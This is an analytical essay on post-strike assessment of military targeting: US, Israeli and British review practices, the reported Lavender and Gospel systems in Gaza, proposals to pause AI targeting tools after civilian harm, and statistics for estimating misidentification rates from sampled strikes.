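Duties to investigate a strike normally depend on a suspicion that someone broke the law, a limit that opponents of a general duty to assess can cite. Many targeting errors raise no such suspicion. An officer who takes every feasible precaution but bombs a school because of a bad map entry may not have broken the law. If nobody investigates because nobody suspects a violation, the map error remains uncorrected.

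Waiting for a suspicion is also somewhat circular. Someone has to know that the building was a school to judge whether the officer took feasible precautions, and learning this may require the assessment that the command didn't make. The Minnesota Protocol, a set of United Nations standards on investigating deaths, avoids this problem by calling for a "post-operation assessment" whenever an attack appears to have caused casualties. The assessment is meant to establish the facts, including the accuracy of the targeting, while full investigations are reserved for suspected war crimes. This comes very close to a general rule on post-strike assessment, and it explicitly includes the identity check. But the protocol is not a treaty, and it says only that the assessment "should" be done.

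### The Pentagon's civilian harm policy

In August 2022, after a series of press investigations into its air strikes, the Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Its 11 objectives included creating a standard procedure for assessing harm, building a common data system for the results, placing specialist staff in the commands, and setting up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study what went wrong and spread the lessons. The plan also aimed to reduce the misidentification of targets, partly by countering officers' tendency to see what they expect.

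The plan explicitly states that its measures are not legally required. This weakens any claim that American practice supports a customary duty to assess strikes, because custom forms only when states believe that the law obliges them to act. It also meant that a later defense secretary could drop much of the plan without conceding that he was breaking the law of war.

DoD Instruction 3000.17, issued in December 2023, turned much of the plan into standing policy. It assigned responsibility for assessing and responding to civilian harm, and required commands to consider information from outside the military. The procedure still starts with some indication of harm, so the policy does not prompt a check when a missile destroys an empty building that staff had wrongly listed as a target.

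According to an article in War on the Rocks, the practices built up over the past 20 years help forces comply with the law and succeed in their operations. The Trump administration evidently valued these practices less, and in early 2025 Hegseth's Pentagon moved to close both the center and the policy office responsible for the work. Congress had written the center into law in late 2022, so Hegseth could not lawfully abolish it by himself, but the center could do little without staff and money. By the time of the Iran war, Central Command reportedly had only one casualty assessor left, and a database for checking allegations had lost its funding.

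Some obligations are harder for a defense secretary to drop because they are in statutes. Congress requires an annual report on civilian casualties from American operations, and a 2018 law requires the Pentagon to have a policy and a senior civilian official for dealing with such casualties. The reporting requirement doesn't guarantee that the count will be thorough or on time. The report is due by May 1, but the Pentagon didn't release the one for 2025 until August 2026.

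Pentagon policy on AI concentrates on the decision to use force. A 2023 directive requires that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment," a phrase that Lyngaas notes is open to interpretation. An officer can satisfy such a rule when approving a target even if no one later checks whether the judgment was right. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any AI output behind it. That should depend partly on how often those sources had been wrong before, which the military will know only if it has kept track.

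The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that support planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to engage. Hudson says the bill would bring software such as Maven more clearly under the policy. However, every function he lists comes before the weapon is released.

### Reviews in Israel and the United Kingdom

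The Israeli military created a fact-finding mechanism under its General Staff in 2014, a year after a government-appointed commission led by the former Supreme Court justice Jacob Turkel recommended one. It examines what the military calls exceptional incidents, typically attacks in which civilians died unexpectedly. The officers conducting an inquiry must come from outside the chain of command involved. They pass their findings to the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. Most of the material stays confidential, which is supposed to encourage soldiers to speak frankly but also prevents outsiders from checking the conclusions.

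The mechanism can work quickly. On April 1, 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars of the aid group World Central Kitchen one after another, killing seven people. Four days later, the military published a summary of its review, admitted that its forces had misidentified the people in the cars as Hamas gunmen, and said it was dismissing two officers. But the case was unusual, because six of the dead held foreign passports, their governments were demanding answers, and the aid group could prove who they were. A review reserved for exceptional incidents provides little information about ordinary ones. Israeli intelligence officers have described skipping even damage checks after strikes on low-ranking suspects.

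Britain has no comparable body. Ceasefire (2025), a civilian rights group, finds that the country lacks a coherent framework for reducing and responding to civilian harm. It says British policy concentrates on protecting civilians from other forces and relies on ad hoc measures to deal with harm from Britain's own operations. The Ministry of Defence says it routinely reviews its air strikes, so in principle a review doesn't have to wait for a complaint. Such a review uncovered the one civilian death the ministry has admitted in the campaign against ISIS. In 2018, analysts reviewing a drone strike in Syria concluded that it had killed a motorcyclist who rode into the area at the last moment. However, a review that relies only on video will miss most people killed indoors.

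| | What starts a review | Who conducts it | What the military publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A report of possible harm, from its own forces or outsiders | A unit not directly involved in the strike | Annual totals and short accounts of accepted cases |
| Israel | Referral of an exceptional incident | Officers outside the chain of command involved | Summaries of selected cases |
| United Kingdom | The ministry's own review after a strike, or an allegation | The ministry and the armed forces | Occasional statements, usually to Parliament |

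All three militaries judge their own strikes, and none routinely publishes the share of its targets that turned out to be misidentified. In 2022, the United States and Britain endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, under which states are to collect and publish data on harm to civilians where "feasible and appropriate." The declaration isn't legally binding, and Israel has not endorsed it. *Tracking civilian harm from use of EWIPA* (2025), by the British disarmament group Article 36, calls understanding the effects of past and current operations the foundation for every other effort to reduce harm.

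### Proposals for a mandatory pause

Hudson wants Congress to adopt a "civilian stop rule." Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system involved from comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of the system's role. He borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team stops releasing new versions if its service fails more often than an agreed limit, and resumes once it has fixed the problem.

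The independent review is the most useful part. The military could not close such a case by calling the strike a human error, because the reviewers would have to trace where the wrong information came from and who relied on it. The suspension is harder to design. If Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, as Hudson says, suspending it everywhere could nearly halt a campaign, and few governments would accept that during a war. "Comparable missions" could be defined more narrowly. After a strike like the one at Minab, for instance, the military might stop attacking fixed buildings whose database entries are more than a year old, but continue to strike launchers that a crew can see firing.

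The software analogy is also inexact, because an engineering team counts failures continuously and stops when the rate gets too high, while Hudson's rule would respond to individual disasters. A missile that kills 150 people at a school would trigger the rule, but 150 missiles that each kill one misidentified man probably would not. Detecting those smaller errors would require an error rate from routine checks, and none of the policies described above produces one.

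A stop rule would also give commanders a new reason not to find harm, because finding it could mean losing their targeting software. If their own assessment cells decided what counts as credible evidence, commanders could avoid a pause by assessing very little. Evidence from hospitals, journalists and groups such as Airwars would have to count toward triggering a pause, and someone outside the chain of command would have to decide whether it was credible.

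## How assessment was dropped for low-ranking targets in Gaza

In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, the Israeli army reportedly kept its post-strike checks for senior commanders but dropped them for the low-ranking suspects its software had picked out. The main source is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham that the magazine published with its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. The army disputes much of their account.

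### How Lavender scored people

In earlier wars, the Israeli army used the term "human target" for a senior commander whom it was prepared to kill at home, even if civilians were with him. Before a strike, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and establish when he was there. This was slow, but the list had only a few dozen names. After October 7, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a human target, regardless of rank. The list grew to tens of thousands of names, including junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

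The officers said Lavender filled the gap. Its developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The model learned which characteristics these people shared and looked for the same ones in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious signs include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

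If Lavender treated frequent changes of address or phone as signs of a militant, the war probably made it less reliable. Frequent moves may single out a militant in peacetime, but the war displaced almost the whole population. One officer said people in Gaza were also changing phones all the time, losing them or giving them to a friend or a wife.

Lavender's training data had another fault. A source who had worked with the system's data scientists said they had included data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defense workers. A model that learns to treat a rescue worker's calls as typical of a militant will tend to flag other civilians who make similar calls.

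Someone also had to choose the score that made a person a target, and the officers said this threshold changed. One of them, identified as B., said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Suppose that 95 percent of the people scoring above 90 are militants, but only 60 percent of those scoring between 80 and 90, and that the two groups are the same size. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 would double the list and cut the share of militants on it from 95 to about 78 percent. The investigation's best-known figure, 37,000 suspected militants, is the peak number of people Lavender flagged, not the number the army attacked.

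Lavender worked alongside a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which marks buildings that the army believes militants use. An earlier +972 report, cited by The Conversation, said the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically." According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, or about 320 a day, which is close to the American pace in Iran. The military said the Gospel helped it find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but it could know whether casualties were reduced only if someone counted them after the strikes.

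### The 90 percent sample and the 20-second review

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that Lavender had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. The 90 percent figure measures precision, though the officers called it accuracy, because the sample contained only people the software had flagged.

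Using a random sample was sensible, and several hundred cases are enough to measure a percentage to within a few points, but the staff may not have measured the right thing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a person could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. If the reviewers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have marked a civil defense worker as correctly flagged. The percentage also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample.

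Checking the files also could not establish who was carrying a phone when the bomb fell, even if a reviewer correctly confirmed that its usual owner was a militant. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, whom the army then bombed in his own house.

B. said that in the human review before each strike, he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the target was a man, usually from the voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife but not one he had given to his brother. The officers said there was no mechanism to detect when a civilian man had been flagged by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

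### Bombing people at home

The army then located its approved targets with a program called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked thousands of them at once and alerted an officer when one entered his family's home. The officers said homes were convenient because the surveillance systems could easily link almost anyone in Gaza to a house. For junior suspects the army used cheaper unguided bombs, which usually destroyed the whole house.

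Software also produced the collateral damage estimate. According to the full text of the investigation, republished by Green Social Thought, the program took the number of people who had lived in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood's population that had supposedly left. If half the neighborhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as five people. In previous operations the army had watched homes to see how many people were living there, but now it skipped this to save time.

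This formula can give the correct total for a neighborhood while being wrong about every house in it. Suppose ten houses each hold a family of ten, and five of the families flee. The program would estimate five people per house. The total of 50 would be correct, but five houses would be empty and the other five would hold ten people each. Because the army waited for its targets to come home, it would mostly bomb the occupied houses, where the estimate was half the true number. Families sheltering with relatives would make the error larger. One source described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

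The tracking could also be out of date when the bomb fell. One officer said that "many times" in his experience, the army attacked a house and the target wasn't there. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family's home where the target turned out not to be inside. In another case, officers understood that a man was home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. He had moved his family to another house in the meantime, but two other families with children were still in the one that was bombed.

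These accounts can't show how often strikes missed the person they were meant to kill. But in each case the officers somehow learned afterwards that the target had been elsewhere, so the information could sometimes be obtained.

### What the army reportedly stopped checking

In previous wars in Gaza, Israeli intelligence followed a strike on a human target with what the army calls bomb damage assessment (BDA), which covers more than the American term with the same abbreviation. Staff checked whether the targeted commander was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to bereaved relatives' phone calls.

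According to the officers, the army abolished this procedure in the current war to save time, "at least in relation to junior militants marked using AI," but continued it for senior Hamas operatives. After a strike on a junior suspect, the air force told officers whether the building had blown up, and they moved on to the next target. They didn't know how many civilians they had killed or whether the suspect was among the dead.

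According to this account, the army still checked damage to the building but no longer checked harm to civilians or the identity of the dead. The old procedure may not have formally required staff to check whether a dead man had been a militant, but it gave them a chance to notice if he had not. For example, staff who heard a family mourning a paramedic would have had a reason to reopen the file.

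The word "abolished" may overstate the change. Human targets had previously been senior commanders, so the army may never have had a routine check for low-ranking targets. The army seems to have extended strikes on homes to a far larger group without extending the assessment that used to follow those strikes.

It is also unclear how long this lasted, because the accounts are hard to reconcile. An officer identified as E. said that the army bombed junior militants on a massive scale only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved Lavender's lists for automatic use about two weeks into the war, and another source said that the tracking of everyone on them began some weeks later. By April 2024, the sources said, the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes.

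### Weighing the officers' account

The six officers described work they had done themselves, and some of it reflects badly on them. Some also defended the system, including B., who said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Officers who approve of a practice have little reason to invent its faults, which makes the factual details more believable. Still, officers who talk to journalists may not be typical, and six people can't describe everything a large army did.

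Fewer separate witnesses also support the claim about BDA than the coverage suggests. The officer's remark about not knowing whom he had killed first appeared in a Local Call report in January 2024. The New Arab's *Israeli officials rely on Gaza health ministry death toll, contradicting public claims* (2024) quotes an officer from the same report saying almost the same thing in different words, so these are probably two translations of one interview. According to Fortune (2024), +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's article on Lavender isn't an independent source either.

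Better corroboration came eight months later in The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), which found that Israel had "routinely failed to conduct post-strike reviews of civilian harm." Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, and Country News says more than 25 of them had helped select and vet targets. The reporters also reviewed dozens of military documents, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. Some interviewees may also have spoken to Abraham, but a group this large must include many who did not.

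*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a repost of the Times article, describes an October 7 order that let officers endanger up to 20 people in each air strike. This agrees with the limit of 15 or 20 that Abraham's sources gave for junior suspects. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed but said it had always acted lawfully. The Times also used data from Airwars, which had documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

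A writer in the *London Review of Books* says their own sources confirmed the wide use of Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy, and describes the Gospel as also finding out where suspects live. This is some evidence that the army used the tools, but it adds nothing about checks after a strike.

The army's replies mostly concern how targets are chosen. It told +972 Magazine that its AI tools merely assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify every target. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes a statement in which the army called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets* (Schrader, 2024) reports that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, later defended using Lavender to collect and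 analyze information. The army also objected to reports that the tools select targets autonomously (IDF, 2024).

The +972 investigation claims that people approved the targets after hardly looking at them. If an officer checks only for a male voice, the database in practice determines who dies, even if the officer's approval is formally required. The dispute is therefore about how much work the analysts did, and only the army's own records could settle it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems, and calls the facts in the investigation contentious.

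Human Rights Watch (2024) had slightly better access to information about the army's digital tools, drawing partly on material the military had put online, apparently by mistake. It considers Lavender's ratings problematic and risky.

However, the army could be right about Lavender and still have skipped assessments. In its replies in the April 2024 investigation, it did not say whether staff checked the results of strikes on junior suspects. The Times and Abraham's sources together make a strong case that the army often did not review civilian harm. The further claim that officers didn't find out whether junior targets were dead rests mainly on Abraham's sources.

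The army's handling of the death toll fits the officers' account. Vice's *Israeli Intelligence Has Deemed Hamas-Run Health Ministry’s Death Toll Figures Generally Accurate*, which relays Abraham's reporting, says Israeli intelligence had studied the Gaza Health Ministry's figures and found them generally accurate. Two years later, Reuters (2026) relayed Israeli media reports that the army accepted a toll of about 70,000. The army was still trying to work out how many of the dead were combatants and how many were civilians, according to a Haaretz report cited by The Intercept (2026). An IDF official responded that the published details did not reflect official data, but The American Israelite's *IDF official says 71,000 killed in Gaza war* notes that Israel had not published its own count. The army would have had a much easier start on separating combatants from civilians if it had recorded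 who died in each strike.

### The database of named fighters

The army did keep a list of militants it believed it had killed. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports figures obtained from a classified military intelligence database as it stood in May 2025. The army confirmed that the database exists.

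The database contained 47,653 names of people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Sources said the names came from the groups' own internal documents, though the journalists couldn't verify this. It listed 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. A source said that each "certain" death had a specific piece of intelligence attached.

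The journalists compared these figures with the Health Ministry's toll at the time, about 53,000:

(53,000 − 8,900) ÷ 53,000 = 83 percent

If only the certain deaths count as militants, the share is 86 percent. Both figures give the share of the dead whom the army had not listed by name as militants, which isn't quite the same as the share who were civilians. The remainder includes fighters whose bodies nobody identified and people who fought without belonging to either group. The sources said the true number of dead militants was probably higher.

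Officials had been giving much larger numbers. Using them in the same calculation shows how much the result depends on the count of fighters:

| Militants killed | Where the figure comes from | Rest of the 53,000 dead |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Database, certain deaths | 86% |
| 8,900 | Database, certain and probable deaths | 83% |
| 17,000 | Southern Command's estimate without names, late 2024 | 68% |
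| 20,000 | Chief of Staff Herzi Halevi, January 2025 | 62% |
| 23,000 | Military sources cited by an Israeli think tank, June 2025 | 57% |

The dates don't match exactly, but even the highest count of militants covers less than half of the dead. That count is also the least reliable. An official security source said that early counts relied on commanders reporting, for example, that they had killed five terrorists. The army's total dropped from 17,000 in August 2024 to 14,000 two months later, so the earlier total must have included errors. Haaretz had found that of 200 "terrorists" whom one division said it had killed, only ten could be verified as Hamas operatives.

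The Health Ministry's toll has problems too. Epstein's *Assessing the Gaza Death Toll After Eighteen Months of War* finds that the ministry's reporting improved significantly after May 2024, but that it still makes large revisions and its methods still have problems. The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* notes that the toll leaves out bodies still under the rubble and deaths from hunger or disease. Adding the missing dead could raise or lower the 83 percent figure, depending on how many of them were fighters.

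The figure also doesn't measure how often the army misidentified its targets. One officer gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians inside. If a bomb kills all 11, 91 percent of the dead are civilians, although the identification was correct. If the target was really a civil defense worker, all 11 are civilians. The totals combine deaths from both kinds of strike with deaths from ground fighting. The journalists received only the numbers, without names or intelligence reports, so they couldn't link any death to a particular strike or to Lavender.

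The database complicates the claim that the army didn't know whom it had killed. Most of the dead militants on it were junior, so by 2025 staff had learned the fate of thousands of low-ranking men. They could have learned this from captured documents, long after officers had moved on to the next target. When the Guardian asked for comment, the army called the published figures incorrect and said its assessments drew on "BDA methodologies" as well as on documents from the armed groups. It didn't say which targets had received a BDA. Three weeks earlier, it had replied to the same findings without disputing them.

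### Time, surveillance and access

The officers said the checks were dropped for lack of time. No staff could thoroughly investigate 320 strikes a day, but an army can assess only some of its strikes and continue striking while it does. Before it approved Lavender, the army found time to manually check several hundred people the system had flagged. Putting the same effort into assessing several hundred strikes would have given it far better information about whom it was killing.

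Officers also seem to have had time to check what the previous week's strikes had done. On days without enough targets, they lowered the threshold, and one said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because attacks had slowed.

Scarce surveillance is a better excuse, but it doesn't explain why the old procedure stopped, because that procedure relied partly on intercepted phone calls. The army could also have left its tracking programs running after each strike. If a supposedly dead man's phone enters another house the next evening, somebody ought to find out who is carrying it. A silent phone would prove little, since it may be broken or out of power, but listing the phones that were still moving would take little effort and show analysts where to look first. They would still need Arabic speakers, who are also scarce, to follow up.

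The army had few soldiers on the ground in the first weeks, when the bombing was heaviest, so they could not visit most strike sites. But the army could have learned a good deal about the results from inside Israel. Gaza's Health Ministry publishes the names and ages of the dead, and the army's estimation software already used a list of each building's residents. Matching the two lists would have identified many of the families killed in houses the army had bombed. It would have missed displaced people sheltering there, so the count would have been a minimum.

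Ground troops later entered Gaza, and some were assigned to examine and identify bodies. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former military ombudsman, said these soldiers told him that most of the people the army claimed to have killed were civilians. His account is secondhand, and he is a harsh critic of the army, but it means that staff had started checking identities in some way.

### The low value of each target

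One of Abraham's sources, who defended the army's reliance on Lavender, thought verifying information was worth an officer's time only if the target was a senior commander. For a junior militant, he said, you accept the software's margin of error. He was talking about checks before a strike, but the same reasoning would rule out checks after it.

American officials have made a similar argument. After the United States dropped a very large bomb on an ISIS tunnel complex in Afghanistan in 2017, Defense Secretary James Mattis said that "digging into tunnels to count dead bodies" was not a good use of troops' time. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which reported the remark, adds that the Pentagon had learned in Vietnam not to judge success by the number of enemies killed. That lesson is sound, and it would have helped the Israeli army. Early in the war, the commander of Unit 8200 circulated a daily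 "war dashboard" of militants killed, and Brik thinks that rewarding officers for high numbers led them to lie. But he and the Pentagon were objecting to the use of body counts to measure success, and an army can find out whom it killed without using the total that way.

Using a target's rank to decide which strikes to check is reasonable if the only question is whether to attack again, because a surviving brigade commander can organize the next battle, while one surviving foot soldier makes almost no difference. But a misidentified man and his family lose just as much whatever rank the army had wrongly given him. What the army can learn from a check also depends on how many other decisions relied on the same source. A mistake about a junior suspect may reveal a fault in the software that flagged thousands of others, while a mistake about a commander may reveal a fault in one man's file.

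By the officers' account, the two groups differed at almost every stage:

| | Senior commanders | Low-ranking suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Officers cross-checked evidence on each man | Lavender's score, with no required look at the raw intelligence |
| Human review | A long procedure | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was male |
| Civilian deaths the army would accept | More than 100 on several occasions | Usually up to 15 or 20 |
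| After the strike | Whether the target died, and how many civilians died with him | Whether the building blew up |

The first column describes the traditional procedure, which officers may not have followed in full in this war. They accepted very high civilian casualties in strikes on commanders, so more checking did not mean less harm, but someone did at least try to find out what the harm was.

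The junior group was also much larger. The 2025 database listed 750 senior Hamas operatives, less than 2 percent of all its names. If the army used a similar definition of "senior" when it decided whom to assess, a rule based on rank excluded about 98 percent of its potential targets from assessment. The army identified these junior targets by machine more often than senior ones, and its officers spent less time on them before a strike.

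The remaining checks, on strikes against commanders, couldn't make up for this. The army had followed many of the commanders for years and knew their names, faces and relatives, so it would rarely have mistaken a civilian for one of them. A review of those strikes could correctly find that nearly every target had been a militant, but it would provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of Lavender's lists. Anyone who later retrained the software would also lack results from the cases in which it had selected the target.

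## Estimating error and harm rates when few strikes are checked

A command that checks only some of its strikes can still estimate how often it hits the wrong people, provided it randomly selects which strikes to check and its checks are reliable. If either condition fails, the estimate can be badly wrong, and checking more strikes in the same way won't fix it.

### What a random sample can establish

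The Israeli army's check of several hundred names from Lavender's list reportedly found an error rate of 10 percent. The exact size of the sample isn't public, but if it was 300, the usual formula for a 95 percent interval gives:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 300) = 0.10 ± 0.034

The 95 percent confidence interval for the whole list's error rate would then run from about 6.6 to 13.4 percent. If staff drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. On a list of 37,000 people, the most that Lavender flagged at any time, this range means roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly flagged.

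The calculation holds only if staff drew the sample at random and the software, the threshold and the population stayed the same afterwards. According to the officers, at least one of these, the threshold, changed.

The interval also accounts only for chance in the sampling, not for mistakes by the reviewers. If one in 20 of the people they marked as correctly flagged was really a civil defense worker with no role in the fighting, the true error rate would be 14.5 percent (10 + 0.05 × 90), outside the interval. Checking 3,000 people instead of 300 would narrow the margin to about one point either way, but the reviewers would make the same mistake in the larger sample.

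### Strikes that someone chose to check

Suppose a command carries out 1,000 strikes, checks 100 of them, and finds that 10 hit the wrong target. It is tempting to report an error rate of 10 percent, but nobody has looked at the other 900. They could all have been correct, or they could all have been errors:

lowest possible rate = 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1 percent

highest possible rate = (10 + 900) ÷ 1,000 = 91 percent

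If staff chose the 100 strikes at random, the estimate is 10 percent, plus or minus about 6 points. The number of checks is the same whether or not the strikes are chosen at random.

The strikes that commands check are usually not a random sample. The American procedure for civilian harm starts with an allegation, so the strikes it examines are probably worse than average. The Israeli army's remaining checks, on strikes against senior commanders, probably had the opposite bias. Without knowing how a military chose its cases, readers can't tell whether the resulting rate is too high or too low.

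Outside groups have the same difficulty. Common Dreams (2020) reports that Amnesty International counted at least 189 American air strikes in Somalia since 2017 and found that nine of them had killed a total of 21 civilians. Those nine are just under 5 percent of the strikes, which is a minimum because Amnesty had not shown that the other 180 were harmless.

### Harm that the checks miss

Even a check of every strike gives the wrong rate if the checks overlook harm. Suppose a command's procedure detects one harmful strike in five and never reports harm where there was none. If it records harm in 2 percent of strikes, then:

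true rate = 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 10 percent

The answer depends heavily on the detection rate. If the procedure detected half of the harmful strikes, the same 2 percent would mean a true rate of 4 percent, and if it detected one in ten, 20 percent. False reports have the opposite effect. If the procedure found one harmful strike in five but also wrongly recorded harm in 1 percent of harmless strikes, the true rate would be only about 5 percent:

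(0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.20 − 0.01) = 5.3 percent

A command can estimate what share of harmful strikes it detects by sending a better-equipped team to investigate some of the same strikes. Khan and Gopal did something close to this in Iraq, and found that one strike in five caused harm. If that rate held for the whole campaign, the coalition's figure of one in 157 would mean that it had detected about 3 percent of harmful strikes. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gives Airwars' minimum count of 71 deaths in Somalia since 2007. Africa Command's total in early 2020 was two, which is also about 3 percent. Both outside counts have problems, so 3 percent is only a rough estimate.

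Comparing overlapping lists of victims is another way to estimate how many deaths none of them recorded. In an earlier invented example, news reports named 40 people killed in a neighborhood, the hospital listed 35, and 25 names appeared on both lists. The hospital therefore recorded 25 of the 40 people in the news reports, or 62.5 percent. If it recorded the same share of all deaths, the true total is 35 ÷ 0.625, or 56, six more than the 50 people named across the two lists.

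This works only if being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other, and in a war it often does. A family with a working phone and an open road can reach both a reporter and a hospital, while a household that died together may appear on neither list, so the estimate will usually be too low.

A record with no harm in it is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a command checks 100 random strikes reliably and finds no harm, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no harmful strikes about 5 percent of the time:

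(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

In a campaign of 13,000 strikes, a harm rate of 3 percent would mean 390 harmful strikes. If the checks detect only one harmful strike in five, the true rate could be as high as 15 percent.

According to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*, Africa Command said it had carried out 110 air strikes in Somalia since June 2017 and found that none had killed or injured a civilian. It later admitted that one of its strikes from this period, near El Buur in April 2018, had killed civilians. The command claimed to have assessed all 110 strikes, so sampling error doesn't explain why its checks missed these deaths.

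### How many checks a campaign needs

The number of random checks a command needs depends on the error rate it expects (p) and the margin it will accept (m):

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

If the expected rate is 10 percent, estimating it with a margin of error of 3 percentage points requires a sample of 385 strikes. A margin of 1 point requires about 3,460.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the campaign. In the 38-day Iran campaign, 385 checks would have covered about 3 percent of the targets, or about ten a day. A command that could properly assess 50 strikes a day, the hypothetical capacity used earlier, would need a fifth of that capacity for these checks. It could use the rest for allegations and urgent re-attack decisions.

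A single overall error rate can hide large differences between kinds of strikes. If 5 percent of strikes on buildings and 30 percent of strikes on individuals are errors, the overall rate will be closer to the rate for whichever kind is more common. A command that wants a rate for each kind needs a separate sample of each.

The main practical problem with a random sample of strikes is that some will be in places nobody can reach. Suppose staff draw 385 strikes, manage to check 300, and find 30 errors. The other 85 could all be correct or all be wrong, so the error rate in the sample lies between 8 and 30 percent, before allowing for sampling error. Those 85 strikes probably differ from the rest, since many will be in remote areas or behind enemy lines. Telephone interviews and satellite images can reduce the number of unchecked strikes but won't eliminate them.

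The Nation's *Death From Above* says the United States lacks the capacity to collect good information on the ground in Somalia. Amanda Sperber, a journalist who investigated strikes there, told Columbia Journalism Review that she offered to connect Africa Command officials with her sources and that they always declined. She understood the command's label "not credible" to mean that it lacked the information to verify an account, not that the account was false. Anyone estimating harm rates should treat such a case as unchecked, but a command that adds up only its confirmed cases will count it as zero harm.

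Some cases remain unclear even when others have collected data. Africa Command confirmed carrying out strikes near Jamaame, in southern Somalia, on November 14 and 15, 2025, but found too little evidence to link them to reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths. A United Nations-led monitoring network had recorded 12 deaths in the area between November 16 and 18, but did not establish which came from air strikes and which from ground fighting. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* notes that the command didn't say whether it had interviewed witnesses.

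Random checks also need staff assigned to look across cases. Margulies cites RAND's criticism, made before the recent cuts, that the US military lacks the structures to monitor trends in civilian harm. Military Times relays a Politico report that Hegseth reduced the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 percent. Even with enough staff, a commander may see little benefit in looking for errors in strikes that nobody has complained about.

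### Why test accuracy does not carry over to the field

A military could try to avoid all this by testing its software before a war and assuming that the results will hold. The published figures for Maven suggest that this would be unwise:

| Conditions | Success rate | Age of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts | Published in 2024 |
| Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% | Published in 2024 |
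| Afghanistan | 70% | Undated, but US forces left in 2021 |
| Philippines | 30% | Undated |
| New terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30%, sometimes below 10% | First generation of models |

The first two figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published and Military Times reported. The next two come from *Point, click, destroy*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. The last row also comes from her book, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

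Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) links the accuracy figure of below 30 percent to deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, while Military Times links it only to bad conditions. "Accuracy" is also ambiguous. A model that misses seven of ten trucks and one that labels seven of ten trucks as launchers could both score 30 percent, but the second is far more dangerous to truck drivers.

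All these figures describe models that the Pentagon has since had at least two years to improve, and no newer official figures by terrain appear to be public. The newest estimate comes from a different war. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. This is a rough estimate of missed targets and doesn't show how many civilian objects the software wrongly flags.

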